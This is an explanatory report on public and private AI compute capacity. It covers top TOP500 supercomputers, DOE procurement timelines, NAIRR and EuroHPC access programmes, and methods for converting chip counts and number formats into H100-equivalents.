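| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, US | 45,000 AMD MI300A | 1.809 exaflops | 2.821 exaflops | 29.7 MW | $600 million |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | 38,416 AMD MI250X | 1.353 exaflops | 2.056 exaflops | 24.6 MW | $600 million |
| Aurora | Argonne, US | 63,744 Intel Max GPUs | 1.012 exaflops | 1.980 exaflops | 38.7 MW | Over $500 million |
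| JUPITER Booster | Jülich, Germany | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | 1.000 exaflops | 1.226 exaflops | 15.8 MW | About €500 million |

The costs are not strictly comparable. Pilz and colleagues give the figures for El Capitan and Frontier, which they call the most expensive government projects. The figure for Aurora is the contract value that the Department of Energy announced in 2019. The figure for JUPITER includes several years of operation and covers the whole system, not just the Booster, which is its GPU part.

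LineShine gets its speed from matrix units inside its CPU cores, which do some of the work that GPUs do in other machines. Each LX2 chip has a peak of 60.3 teraflops at 64-bit precision. The peak doubles at 32 bits and again at 16, which gives the whole machine about 11 exaflops at 16 bits. Dongarra puts each chip at 690 watts, so the 45,360 chips use 31 MW, leaving 11 MW of the listed power for memory, network and everything else. He does not identify the chip's manufacturer or the manufacturing process in his report. The machine runs mathematical software from Huawei, which hints at the chip's origin but does not prove it.

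Sun Yat-sen University announced the result in *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). Lu Yutong, the chief designer, led the university's team. Dongarra says the machine is meant for science and engineering, often with AI and simulation in the same job, and researchers have used it for such work. One team modelled the world's atmosphere, oceans, land and ice on a one-kilometre grid, at about one simulated year per day. Another screened 10 trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours, using a fast AI model to search and slower physical simulations to keep it accurate. Researchers submitted 14 LineShine projects for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, the main awards for supercomputer applications, and six became finalists.

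**El Capitan** belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Its main purpose is stockpile stewardship, the use of simulation rather than test explosions to judge whether ageing warheads still work. Livermore says it is about 22 times as capable as Sierra, the laboratory's previous flagship. El Capitan has the highest score on the lower-precision test, HPL-MxP. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists that score as 16.7 exaflops, about twice LineShine's.

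**Frontier** and **Aurora** serve open science, such as research on materials, energy and climate. In 2022, Frontier became the first machine on the list to pass an exaflop. Aurora has more accelerators than any of the other four but reached only 51% of its peak on HPL. Aurora now also runs work for the Genesis Mission, the federal programme that applies AI to scientific discovery.

**JUPITER** is Europe's only exascale machine. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre operates it for EuroHPC, the joint supercomputing body of the European Union and participating countries. Each of its GH200 superchips pairs a CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. JUPITER uses about 40% as much power as Aurora for almost the same HPL score. Much of its hardware could also be used in a company cluster.

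### Lux, a laboratory machine for AI

The Department of Energy's newest large machine is closer to what AI companies build. Lux, at Oak Ridge, has just over 4,000 AMD MI355X GPUs in about 500 nodes. Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists three speeds:

- 317 petaflops at 64-bit precision, for simulation
- 20 exaflops at 8-bit precision, for AI training
- 40 exaflops at 4-bit precision, for inference

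The department now calls AI "Super Intelligence", so the laboratory's own pages describe Lux as an "SI" machine.

The totals can be checked against the speed of each GPU, which is 78 teraflops at 64 bits and 5 petaflops at 8 bits. The 64-bit total implies 4,064 GPUs, and the rounded 8-bit total implies 4,000. The 8-bit figure is a dense speed, which means it does not assume that the chip can skip zeros.

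Lux entered the November 2026 list in 14th place with 220.79 petaflops, a tenth of LineShine's score. The gap is much smaller in 8-bit arithmetic. Dongarra gives LineShine about 40 × 10^18 operations per second on 8-bit integers, twice Lux's rate on 8-bit floating-point numbers, although LineShine has eleven times as many chips. This comparison is approximate because the integer and floating-point figures are not quite equivalent.

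Lux and a larger successor, Discovery, are part of a $1 billion deal between the department and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). AMD is paying part of the cost of Lux and will control a share of the machine's computing time.

### From mission need to delivery

To buy a flagship computer, a US laboratory needs a series of formal approvals from the Department of Energy, called critical decisions. The laboratory must first show a mission need, meaning scientific or defence work that existing machines cannot do. It then compares the options and estimates a range of costs. Later approvals fix the budget, performance and schedule, and allow the main spending to begin. The last one confirms that the finished machine does what the department paid for.

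Manufacturers compete for the contract while these approvals proceed. The laboratory publishes its technical requirements with a set of test programs, and the bidders predict how fast their proposed machines will run them. The winner often bids with chips that do not exist yet. Converge Digest's *HPE to Build Discovery Supercomputer and Lux AI Cluster for ORNL* describes Discovery's CPUs and MI430X GPUs as next-generation products. Meanwhile, the laboratory prepares power and cooling, and its programmers adapt scientific codes to the new design. Once installed, the machine goes through acceptance tests and a period of early use before most researchers get access.

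Past machines show how long this takes, even counting only from the public announcement:

- **Summit:** the department announced it in November 2014 and opened it in June 2018, about three and a half years later.
- **Frontier:** the contract came in May 2019 with a target of 2021. The machine passed an exaflop in May 2022.
- **Aurora:** in March 2019 the department and Intel promised an exascale machine by the end of 2021. About half of it was running HPL in November 2023, and it passed an exaflop in the June 2024 list, some two and a half years late.
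- **El Capitan:** the department announced the contract in August 2019. Installation began in July 2023, and the machine entered the list in November 2024.

Setting requirements and taking bids adds more years. Oak Ridge asked manufacturers for proposals for Discovery in 2024, chose HPE and AMD in 2025, and expects its first users in 2029. A reasonable planning estimate is five years from the request for proposals to general use, and more if counted from the mission need. China was somewhat faster with LineShine. Construction of its building began in November 2022, hardware development began in 2023, and the machine first powered on in December 2025.

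Lux opened to scientists on 16 November 2026, less than 13 months after Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) announced it in October 2025. This was possible because the department formed a partnership with AMD and the machine used a GPU that AMD was already selling. Discovery, by contrast, follows what Electronics360 calls the older, more traditional procurement model. Much of the delay in a normal purchase therefore comes from choosing to wait for a new design, which a laboratory can avoid if existing chips suit its work. Existing chips may be increasingly unsuitable for simulation, since chipmakers now prioritize AI.

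### Planned machines and their dates

Even Lux opened at least seven months late. It was originally scheduled for early 2026, but in July, StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* described it as under construction, with the first projects due in October. It opened in mid-November.

Discovery has kept to its published dates so far. In October 2025, the plan was delivery in 2028 and user operations in 2029. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) still gives 2028 for delivery. Some reports say that Discovery will "come online" in 2028, which can make it look a year closer to use than it is. To check for delays, one has to compare delivery dates with delivery dates, or first-user dates with first-user dates.

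The other announced machines have these target dates:

| Machine | Laboratory | Hardware | Announced date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | First half of 2026 |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Late 2026 |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Late 2027 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | About 2027 |
| FugakuNEXT | RIKEN, Japan | Fujitsu CPUs and Nvidia GPUs | About 2030 |

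Equinox is the smaller companion to a planned 100,000-GPU machine at Argonne. Doudna is for open science and succeeds Perlmutter. Mission is for nuclear-weapons work, and Vision is for unclassified research. Japan expects its next flagship, FugakuNEXT, to replace Fugaku about ten years after Fugaku entered service in 2020.

The TOP500 offers a partial check on Equinox and Doudna, both due in 2026. The largest newcomer in November was South Korea's Hanggang, in 12th place with 342.6 petaflops, and Lux was the next largest, so Equinox and Doudna either scored lower or were not listed. This could mean they are delayed, but a laboratory may open a machine before it runs HPL, and some Blackwell chips are very slow at the 64-bit arithmetic HPL uses. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) links the lack of new machines to hyperscalers' purchases of memory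 and other scarce components, which laboratories also need.

The safest approach is to classify all five machines as planned until a laboratory confirms that users have access. Aurora's history suggests allowing a year or two of delay for any machine that relies on unreleased chips.

### What the list leaves out

TOP500 says its list covers commercially available systems "known to us". Its staff compare sources and contact a random sample of sites to verify the details. This helps catch errors in the entries but does little to find machines that nobody has reported.

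Most of the machines missing from the list belong to companies. In March 2024 Meta disclosed two clusters of 24,576 H100s each. Either would probably have outscored Eagle, which has 14,400 of the same chip, but Meta submitted neither. Public institutions sometimes decline to submit machines too. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois kept Blue Waters off the list because it thought the ranking was a poor guide to useful work.

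Intelligence agencies are harder to assess. The US National Security Agency stopped submitting machines to the TOP500 after 1998, so its present capacity is unknown. Some machines used for secret work are on the list, however, including El Capitan. A US government total based on the TOP500 is a minimum, and outsiders have no sound way to estimate how much to add.

Among governments, China accounts for the largest known gap in the TOP500 list. It had 228 systems on the list in November 2019. By November 2026 it had 18, compared with 163 for the United States, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). The number fell partly because old machines dropped off the list and partly because Chinese owners stopped submitting new ones. Pilz and colleagues date the end of submissions to 2022 and suggest that the owners wanted to avoid scrutiny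 and US sanctions.

At least one exascale machine is missing from the TOP500 as a result. The supercomputing centre in Qingdao completed OceanLight in March 2021, more than a year before Frontier's record, but never submitted it. Outsiders learned about its speed largely from scientific papers, including one that won a Gordon Bell Prize. LineShine was unlisted until about six months after it first powered on, when it appeared in first place. The TOP500's organisers said in November 2026 that they had received no report of another big Chinese system, which does not establish how many exist. For Chinese systems, research papers and prize entries are often better evidence than the ranking.

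The three company machines in the top ten, Eni's HPC7 and HPC6 and Microsoft's Eagle, do not belong in a government total. Eni is a company with its own commercial work to run, even though it is partly state-owned and HPC7 uses the same AMD chips as El Capitan. Together the three machines have 1,611 petaflops on HPL, so counting all ten as government machines would overstate the top ten's public capacity by about a fifth.

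## How to measure public compute programmes

A TOP500 entry describes a single machine, but the advertised size of a public compute programme may combine machines that the government owns, parts of machines that other users also need, credits for company clouds, computing time donated by companies, and unspent money. Each should have its own total. Otherwise, chips that researchers can use today are added to chips that are still out to tender.

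### What a programme's total may contain

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers access to AI computing, data and software. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, leads the programme. Its list of contributions includes:

- $24 million worth of time on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's rented AI servers
- $20 million in credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud
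- one million GPU-hours of donated cloud time
- up to four exaflops of AI computing from the chipmaker Cerebras
- time on Summit, the former record holder at Oak Ridge
- use of Anthropic's Claude model for ten researchers working on climate change

Dollars, hours, speeds and access to models cannot be added together. Converting credits into hours requires a price per hour, which the list does not give. At $2 per GPU-hour, $20 million would buy 10 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 1,140 GPUs for a year. At $4, it would buy half as many. Both prices are illustrative, and users also spend credits on storage and finished models. Unless the provider states the hours, it is safer to leave credits in dollars.

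Even where the hardware is known, a programme may control only a small part of its time. In 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University calculated that the six computing resources first offered through NAIRR had a combined peak of 3.77 exaflops at 16-bit precision, or about 5,000 H100s by CSET's conversion. CSET estimated that the programme had awarded 3.2 × 10^24 operations of that capacity to AI projects. Running at peak speed, the full set of machines would complete that many operations in about 849,000 seconds, which is less than ten days.

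That estimate is somewhat low, because CSET left out 750,000 hours of awards that were not tied to a particular machine. But the machines also ran climate models, materials simulations and other work for their regular users, so AI researchers got much less compute than the figure of "5,000 H100s" suggests.

### From GPU-hours to chips

Most programmes award time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour, so 720 GPU-hours could mean one GPU for a 30-day month or 720 GPUs for an hour. To find the average number of chips that an award keeps busy:

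Number of GPUs = GPU-hours ÷ hours in the period

A 30-day month has 720 hours and a year has 8,760. The result assumes that the chips run continuously, but real machines have a little downtime.

Some centres award node-hours instead. Converting them requires the number of GPUs per node:

GPU-hours = node-hours × GPUs per node

A thousand node-hours equal 6,000 GPU-hours on Summit but 4,000 on Frontier. CSET's count of the time awarded through NAIRR, about 3.3 million "GPU or node hours", mixes the two units, so converting it into a number of chips requires going back to the individual awards.

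GPU-hours are also an imperfect measure, because an hour on a new chip is worth several on an old one. For this reason, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which allocates time on the national research machines, has made its GPU awards in Reference GPU Units since 2024. Each GPU model has a value in these units based on its performance. If one model were worth four units and a newer one twelve, an award of 12 unit-years would provide three of the older GPUs for a year or one of the newer. One drawback is that the Alliance has no figures for capacity and demand in the new unit before 2024, so its report uses Reference GPU Units in one table and GPU-years in the next.

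Other units are specific to one machine. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a training talk for NAIRR applicants, works through a request for a university course. The 150 students each need a GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks, or 3,000 hours in total. Jetstream2, the cloud system at Indiana University, charges 32 service units per hour for the server size they need, so the request is for 96,000 units. Each student needs only half an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, so the 96,000 units are equivalent to 1,500 hours on a whole GPU, or about two A100s for a month.

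### EuroHPC and its AI Factories

When the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) buys a supercomputer, the EU usually pays part of the price, and the host country, sometimes with partners, pays the rest. They split the computing time roughly according to how much each paid. JUPITER, for example, is both a German national machine and a European one, so listing it under both headings counts its chips twice.

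In February 2026 EuroHPC JU (2026) reported that it had procured 12 supercomputers. This count of purchases includes Alice Recoque, which was ordered for France and has yet to reach an exaflop on the TOP500. The machines also differ greatly in how useful they are for AI. IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, names five that are open to applicants across Europe: LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, JUPITER, MeluXina in Luxembourg and Deucalion in Portugal. LUMI has the same AMD accelerators as Frontier, and Leonardo has Nvidia A100s. Deucalion consists mostly of CPUs, so it is poorly suited to training a large model. An installed total for AI should therefore list accelerators by type and leave out the CPU-only parts.

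An AI Factory is a centre that combines time on a EuroHPC supercomputer with technical advice, training and other services. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* describes start-ups and businesses as the main intended users. Some factories are built around an existing machine and others around a new or upgraded one, so the 19 that EuroHPC was setting up in February 2026 do not represent 19 additional supercomputers. Antennas give users in other countries a local office and a remote link to a factory's machine. In April 2026 EuroHPC JU opened a call for proposals to coordinate the factories and Antennas, which should make the services easier to find but does not add any chips.

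Companies apply for time through a track called Industrial Innovation. Bayern Innovativ, the innovation agency of the German state of Bavaria, describes its three levels:

- **Playground** offers a small amount of time for one to three months, for companies that want to try the machines.
- **Fast Lane** offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most three months.
- **Large Scale** offers more than 50,000 GPU-hours over three, six or 12 months.

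Access is free for start-ups and small and medium-sized companies. Applicants for Fast Lane have to show that they need the computing time, and the factory's staff help them use it.

An award's name is a poor guide to how many chips a company can use at once. A Fast Lane award of 50,000 GPU-hours, spread evenly over three months, would occupy about 23 GPUs. A Large Scale award just above the threshold would occupy six if spread over a year. To judge whether an award could support a large training run, one needs to know the total GPU-hours, the length of the project and the most GPUs that a single job may use.

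EuroHPC has separate access routes for scientists, ranging from short benchmark projects, which test whether a program runs well on a machine, to very large allocations for leading research. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) covers scientific uses of AI, including work on large language models. It had six cut-off dates in 2026, about two months apart. An applicant who just misses one waits about two months before the review begins, and counting chips does not capture this delay.

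EuroHPC also intends to buy time from much larger AI gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) is open until February 2027, so all of the gigafactories' capacity should be counted as planned.

### The US National AI Research Resource

NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024. By CSET's estimate, Summit supplied 87.5% of its original peak speed, but Oak Ridge was due to retire the machine that October. Without Summit, the initial resources would have been equivalent to about 625 H100s. NSF's page of contributions still includes Summit, although the January 2026 list from Dahan and colleagues omits it.

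The newer list shows what replaced it. The table covers the accelerators in the federally supported systems.

| Accelerator | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or GH200 | 1,360 | Vista 608, DeltaAI 456, Expanse AI 136, Bridges-2 80, Anvil AI 80 |
| Nvidia A100 | At least 904 | Delta 400, Jetstream2 360, Anvil 64, Lonestar6 48, PATh at least 32 |
| Nvidia V100 | 472 | Bridges-2 264, Expanse 208 |
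| Nvidia A40 | 400 | Delta |
| Nvidia RTX 5000 | 360 | Frontera |
| Intel Gaudi | 336 | Voyager |

The total is about 3,800 accelerators, not counting several experimental systems such as the two Cerebras machines in Pittsburgh. Little more than a third are recent enough to be of much use for large models. An A100 has about a third of an H100's speed at 16-bit precision, so the 904 A100s are equivalent to only about 300 H100s. The V100s are the type of chip Summit used in 2018.

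The table gives the full size of each system, but NAIRR can allocate only part of it. ACCESS, NSF's older programme for sharing research computers, awards time on some of the same machines, so adding its capacity to NAIRR's would count those machines twice.

#### Donated time

Company donations are harder to measure because a pledge can stay listed while the service is unavailable. In January 2026, the cloud services open to applicants were those of Microsoft, Voltage Park, and IBM and its partners. Dahan and colleagues listed Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "on pause". The $24 million of DGX Cloud time on NSF's page therefore shows what Nvidia promised during the pilot, but it is a poor guide to what a researcher could request two years later.

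Contributions can also take a long time to reach users. One of the partners is OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Its *Two Years In* reports that OpenMined had only just received approval for its first project under Deep Partnerships, the part of NAIRR in which companies and non-profits work closely with selected researchers.

The donation from the cloud company Voltage Park is the easiest to measure, because NSF stated both the amount and the chip. The company donated one million H100 hours, enough to occupy 1,389 H100s for a month or 114 for a year. All the H100-class chips in the federal systems could provide slightly less than that in a month of continuous use (1,360 × 720 = 979,200 GPU-hours). The donation is substantial for NAIRR, but it was made only once, whereas the federal chips could provide about the same amount every month, shared between NAIRR and their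 other users.

#### How NAIRR awards time

Researchers apply with a description of up to three pages that explains the project and shows how they calculated the computing time they need. At least two reviewers assess each proposal, in rounds held about once a month. A committee with members from every provider then matches the successful projects to machines, and may change the amount of time or offer a different system. Applicants get an answer within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. Successful applicants must use the time within 12 months and make the results openly available. Start-up projects last up to three months on one system, and reviewers decide on them within two weeks.

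The NAIRR pilot's 2024 FAQ sets no upper limit on the size of a request. If a good project needs more than its chosen machine can spare, the applicants receive part of the time they requested or move to another machine. High demand may therefore lead to smaller awards instead of a longer queue. At one early count, the pilot had received more than 600 requests and had about 350 approved projects under way. This suggests demand exceeded supply, but some of the remaining requests may have been weak or still under review. A proper measure of oversubscription would divide the GPU-hours requested by the GPU-hours available.

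Award sizes vary widely. Nvidia gave each project on its donated cloud at least four DGX nodes (32 GPUs) for at least a month, a minimum of 23,040 GPU-hours. Projects on Summit were supposed to need at least a fifth of the machine, or about 5,500 GPUs, though only for a limited time. No current system in the federal list has that many accelerators.

Counting projects or teams is a poor substitute for these figures, because a course that needs two GPUs for a month counts as much as a team that needs hundreds. In September 2026 NSF put the number of projects at more than 800. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) counted about 900 research teams and educators.

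#### Budget and operating body

Congress provided $30 million for NAIRR in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the University of Colorado's summary of the spending agreement. That is a twentieth of what El Capitan cost. The full cost of NAIRR's computing is higher, because the federal machines have their own budgets and companies donate the rest.

NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) requests $655 million for AI, about a third less than the $965 million in NSF's 2025 plan. The request includes support for moving NAIRR beyond the pilot stage, but quoting $655 million as a compute budget would be wrong because the money also has to pay for research grants, education and AI institutes.

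In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre for the programme, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. The centre will run a single national portal, help users and coordinate the providers. Bruch gives the award as $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for bids, says the money cannot be used to buy infrastructure, so estimates of future chips should exclude the $35 million.

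NAIRR still has no law of its own. The CREATE AI Act would give it one, and the House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in June 2026. Committee approval does not create or fund a programme, so the bill does not affect a count of capacity.

### The United Kingdom and other countries

The UK AI Research Resource has public machines in Bristol and Cambridge, and their GPUs need to be counted separately because they differ in speed and software. The main machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which Nvidia calls the country's most powerful AI supercomputer. It uses the same GH200 superchips as JUPITER. Dawn, in Cambridge, uses Intel GPUs from the same family as Aurora's.

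The British government also has a 2030 target for expanding the programme, expressed as a multiple of its earlier capacity. Converting the target into a number of chips requires knowing which machines formed the baseline and which number format was used to measure their capacity. The target should never be added to the capacity of installed machines, because a machine that opens in Cambridge before 2030 contributes to the target and would be counted twice.

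In some countries the public share of the hardware is less obvious. India's IndiaAI Mission relies largely on privately owned GPUs, and the government pays part of the hourly price for approved users. The useful measure is the number of GPU-hours the government has subsidised, because the providers may sell the remaining time to other customers.

South Korea has a large public supercomputer, Hanggang, and its government also buys GPUs that private cloud companies host. News reports on its plans often combine the government's orders with larger ones from companies such as Samsung, but only the government's orders belong in a public total. Japan has public research machines, including RIKEN's Fugaku, and also subsidises AI hardware at domestic cloud companies. When a subsidy covers part of a company's cluster, only the time the company must reserve for public users, if any, counts as public.

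### A large award beside one company building

A start-up that wins the Fast Lane maximum of 50,000 GPU-hours on JUPITER and uses them all in a 30-day month (720 hours) has the equivalent of about 69 GPUs running continuously. Each building at OpenAI's Abilene campus contains 50,000 GPUs, according to the builder, Crusoe, so one building can supply that many GPU-hours in an hour.

The same calculation works for other amounts:

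| Amount of time | GPU-hours | GPUs for 30 days | Same GPU-hours at one Abilene building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum Nvidia award through NAIRR | 23,040 | 32 | 28 minutes |
| Fast Lane maximum | 50,000 | 69 | 1 hour |
| Voltage Park's whole donation to NAIRR | 1,000,000 | 1,389 | 20 hours |
| All of JUPITER for 30 days | 16,945,920 | 23,536 | 14 days |

The last column still makes the public programmes look larger relative to Abilene than they are, because Abilene's Blackwell chips are faster than the H100 generation. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole campus implies about 127,000 H100-equivalents per building, or roughly 2.5 per chip. At peak 8-bit speed, one building could match the Fast Lane award in about 24 minutes, Voltage Park's donation in about eight hours, and a month of computing on JUPITER in five and a half days.

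However, an award is one applicant's share of a supercomputer, while a building is a whole facility that OpenAI can divide among many experiments and users. Few of OpenAI's own researchers are likely to have 50,000 GPUs to themselves. JUPITER could supply 339 Fast Lane awards a month if it did nothing else. In H100-equivalents, the whole machine is a little under a fifth the size of one Abilene building, while the start-up's 69 GPUs are about one two-thousandth. The first ratio is the better measure of public capacity, because the second depends mostly on how many applicants EuroHPC chooses to serve.

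## How to convert different chips and number formats to one unit

Counting chips would have made JUPITER look too large beside an Abilene building, because each Abilene GPU is about two and a half times as fast as each of JUPITER's at 8-bit arithmetic. Converting both to H100-equivalents corrects for this. The conversion is simple, but a manufacturer may publish ten or more speeds for the same chip, and most mistakes come from choosing the wrong one.

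### The formula

H100-equivalents = number of chips × dense peak speed per chip ÷ dense peak speed of an H100

The chip's speed and the H100's speed have to be in the same number format. For 8-bit speeds, Epoch AI divides by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second (1.979 petaflops). The H100's 16-bit speed is half that, 0.99 petaflops. If a site has several kinds of chip, each kind has to be converted separately before the results are added.

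Colossus 1 is a good example because its chip mix is public. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* lists 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200 GPUs. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the first two groups count as 200,000 H100-equivalents. Each GB200 GPU has a dense 8-bit speed of 5 petaflops, so 30,000 of them total 150 exaflops. Dividing that by the H100's 1.979 petaflops gives about 75,800 H100-equivalents. The cluster's total is therefore about 276,000, the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

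The table shows dense peak speeds per chip, based on data sheets from Nvidia and AMD. Some chips have two 64-bit ratings, one for their vector units, which apply an operation to a list of numbers, and one for their matrix units, which multiply blocks of numbers and are often twice as fast.

| Chip | 64-bit, vector / matrix (teraflops) | 16-bit (petaflops) | 8-bit (petaflops) | 4-bit (petaflops) | H100-equivalents at 8 bits |
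|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 34 / 67 | 0.99 | 1.98 | None | 1 |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | 40 / 40 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 | 2.53 |
| Nvidia GB300, per GPU | 1.4 / 1.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15 | 2.53 |
| AMD MI250X (Frontier) | 47.9 / 95.7 | 0.38 | 0.38, integers only | 0.38, integers only | 0.19 |
| AMD MI300A (El Capitan) | 61.3 / 122.6 | 0.98 | 1.96 | None | 0.99 |
| AMD MI355X (Lux) | 78.6 / 78.6 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 | 2.54 |

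### Dense and sparse speed

Many AI chips can skip some multiplications by zero. In the usual scheme, two of every four neighbouring numbers in a matrix must be zero. The chip stores only the other two and does half the work, so its rated speed doubles. But a model has to be prepared to fit this pattern, and to the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most large training runs use 8-bit numbers without it. Dense speed, the rated speed without this skipping, is therefore the better basis for comparison.

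Data sheets often display the sparse speed more prominently. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 teraflops in 8-bit arithmetic, with an asterisk because the figure assumes sparsity. The dense speed is half that, 1,979 teraflops. Multiplying 100,000 H100s by the sparse speed and dividing by the dense speed gives 200,000 H100-equivalents. Using sparse speeds for both gives the right answer only for chips with the same two-to-one ratio.

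The H100's 64-bit ratings have no asterisk and don't need halving, because the chip doesn't skip zeros in that format. Halving them would understate its 64-bit speed by a factor of two.

The GB200 sheet is also easy to misread, because 720 appears on two neighbouring lines with different meanings. For a rack of 72 GPUs, Nvidia lists 4-bit speeds of 1,440 petaflops sparse and 720 dense, but at 8 bits it lists only the sparse speed, which is also 720. The dense 8-bit speed is 360 petaflops per rack, or 5 per GPU.

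### Which number format to use

Pilz and colleagues use 16-bit speed for their main trends. Their data start in 2019, when AI developers were training mostly in 16-bit or 32-bit formats, and 92% of the systems in their analysis have a 16-bit rating. However, a fixed 16-bit measure leaves out what companies gained by moving to 8 bits.

Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites use fixed 8-bit speed, which is closer to current practice. But many older chips have no 8-bit floating-point mode, and some are no faster at 8 bits than at 16.

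Another option is to use each chip's highest speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits. Pilz and colleagues do this to decide which systems are large enough for their dataset, because almost every AI chip has at least one such rating. This method can overrate machines from the early 2020s, whose chips had fast 8-bit modes before developers commonly trained models that way. Including 4-bit speed would change the results again. The 550,000 GPUs that Musk reported at Colossus 2 in September 2026 are equivalent to 1.39 million H100s at 8 bits, but to 3.9 million if their dense 4-bit speed is divided by the H100's 8-bit speed.

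For recent Nvidia and AMD chips, the choice between 16 and 8 bits makes almost no difference. A GB200 GPU is 2.53 times as fast as an H100 in both formats, and an MI300A is 0.99 times as fast in both. It matters a great deal for some government machines, as Frontier and LineShine show:

| Machine | H100-equivalents at 16 bits | H100-equivalents at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 14,900 | 7,400 |
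| LineShine | 11,100 | 20,200 |

Measured in H100 equivalents, Frontier is a third larger than LineShine at 16 bits, but LineShine is almost three times as large as Frontier at 8 bits. The H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Frontier's MI250X chips run no faster, so Frontier's total halves. LineShine runs nearly four times as fast, so its total nearly doubles.

Both 8-bit totals in this table are for integers, because the MI250X has no 8-bit floating-point mode and Dongarra's report on LineShine gives only an integer rate. An 8-bit speed is ambiguous unless it specifies integer or floating point. The two speeds used to be the same on Nvidia's leading AI chips, but on the GB300 integer speed is a thirtieth of floating-point speed. The Colossus 2 chips total about 2,750 exaflops in 8-bit floating point but about 620 × 10^18 operations per second on 8-bit integers.

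The number format can also change a comparison between countries. In March 2025, the American systems in Pilz and colleagues' dataset had 4.8 times the 16-bit speed of the Chinese ones. The ratio was 7.7 in H100-equivalents based on each chip's speed in its lowest supported precision. Switching to the second measure shrinks the Chinese total by over 40% and the American total by less than 10%, as one would expect if most of the Chinese chips gained little or nothing from 8-bit arithmetic.

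Dense 8-bit floating-point speed is the best default for measuring AI capacity in 2026. A 16-bit measure is better for trends that go back to 2019 or when a machine has no comparable 8-bit rating.

### One chip or two

The word "superchip" doesn't indicate how many GPUs to count, since a GB200 superchip has two and the GH200 superchips in JUPITER have one.

SpaceX's filing lists 110,000 "GB200 processors", which could mean individual GPUs or superchips with two GPUs each. The total is 278,000 H100-equivalents (550 exaflops at 8 bits) if they are GPUs and 556,000 if they are superchips. The filing's power figure implies 1.9 kilowatts per processor, which is reasonable for one GPU and its share of a server but too little for a superchip, whose two GPUs alone can draw more than 2 kilowatts. Epoch AI uses the lower total.

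The opposite mistake is to count the 36 superchips in a rack and multiply by the speed of a single GPU, which underestimates the rack's capacity by half. The safest method is to convert every count to GPUs before looking up a speed, then check the result against power use.

### AI exaflops and HPL exaflops

Nvidia calls its GB200 rack "an exascale computer in a single rack". This is true at 4 bits, where the rack's sparse speed is 1.44 exaflops. At 64 bits, the precision used for the TOP500, the rack's speed is 2.88 petaflops, and about 980 racks would be needed to equal El Capitan's listed peak.

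No single multiplier converts an HPL score into AI speed. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar HPL scores, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast at 8 bits. Eagle's 14,400 H100s count as 14,400 H100-equivalents, while Fugaku's 4.3 exaflops at 8 bits equal about 2,200. Estimating Fugaku's AI capacity from its HPL score, using Eagle's ratio of H100-equivalents to HPL, would give about 11,300, five times the correct figure.

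The mixed-precision test HPL-MxP shows a similar spread. TOP500 reports in its June 2026 list that LineShine was 3.6 times as fast on this test as on HPL, El Capitan was 9.2 times as fast, and SoftBank's CHIE-4 was 24.4 times as fast.

### Testing the 2,200 exaflops at Argonne

In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced two machines for Argonne National Laboratory, Equinox with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs and Solstice with 100,000. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* reported Nvidia's claim that together they would deliver 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance". The article said this would make them more powerful than El Capitan, but that it was unclear whether the figure was an HPL score or a theoretical maximum.

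Dividing by the number of chips identifies the format:

2,200 exaflops ÷ 110,000 GPUs = 20 petaflops per GPU

The GB200 sheet lists 1,440 petaflops of sparse 4-bit speed for 72 GPUs, or 20 petaflops per GPU. Only this listed speed matches the advertised figure, since dense 4-bit and sparse 8-bit speed are both 10 petaflops per GPU and dense 8-bit speed is 5. The advertised figure is therefore a theoretical maximum in the shortest number format, calculated as if half the numbers were zero.

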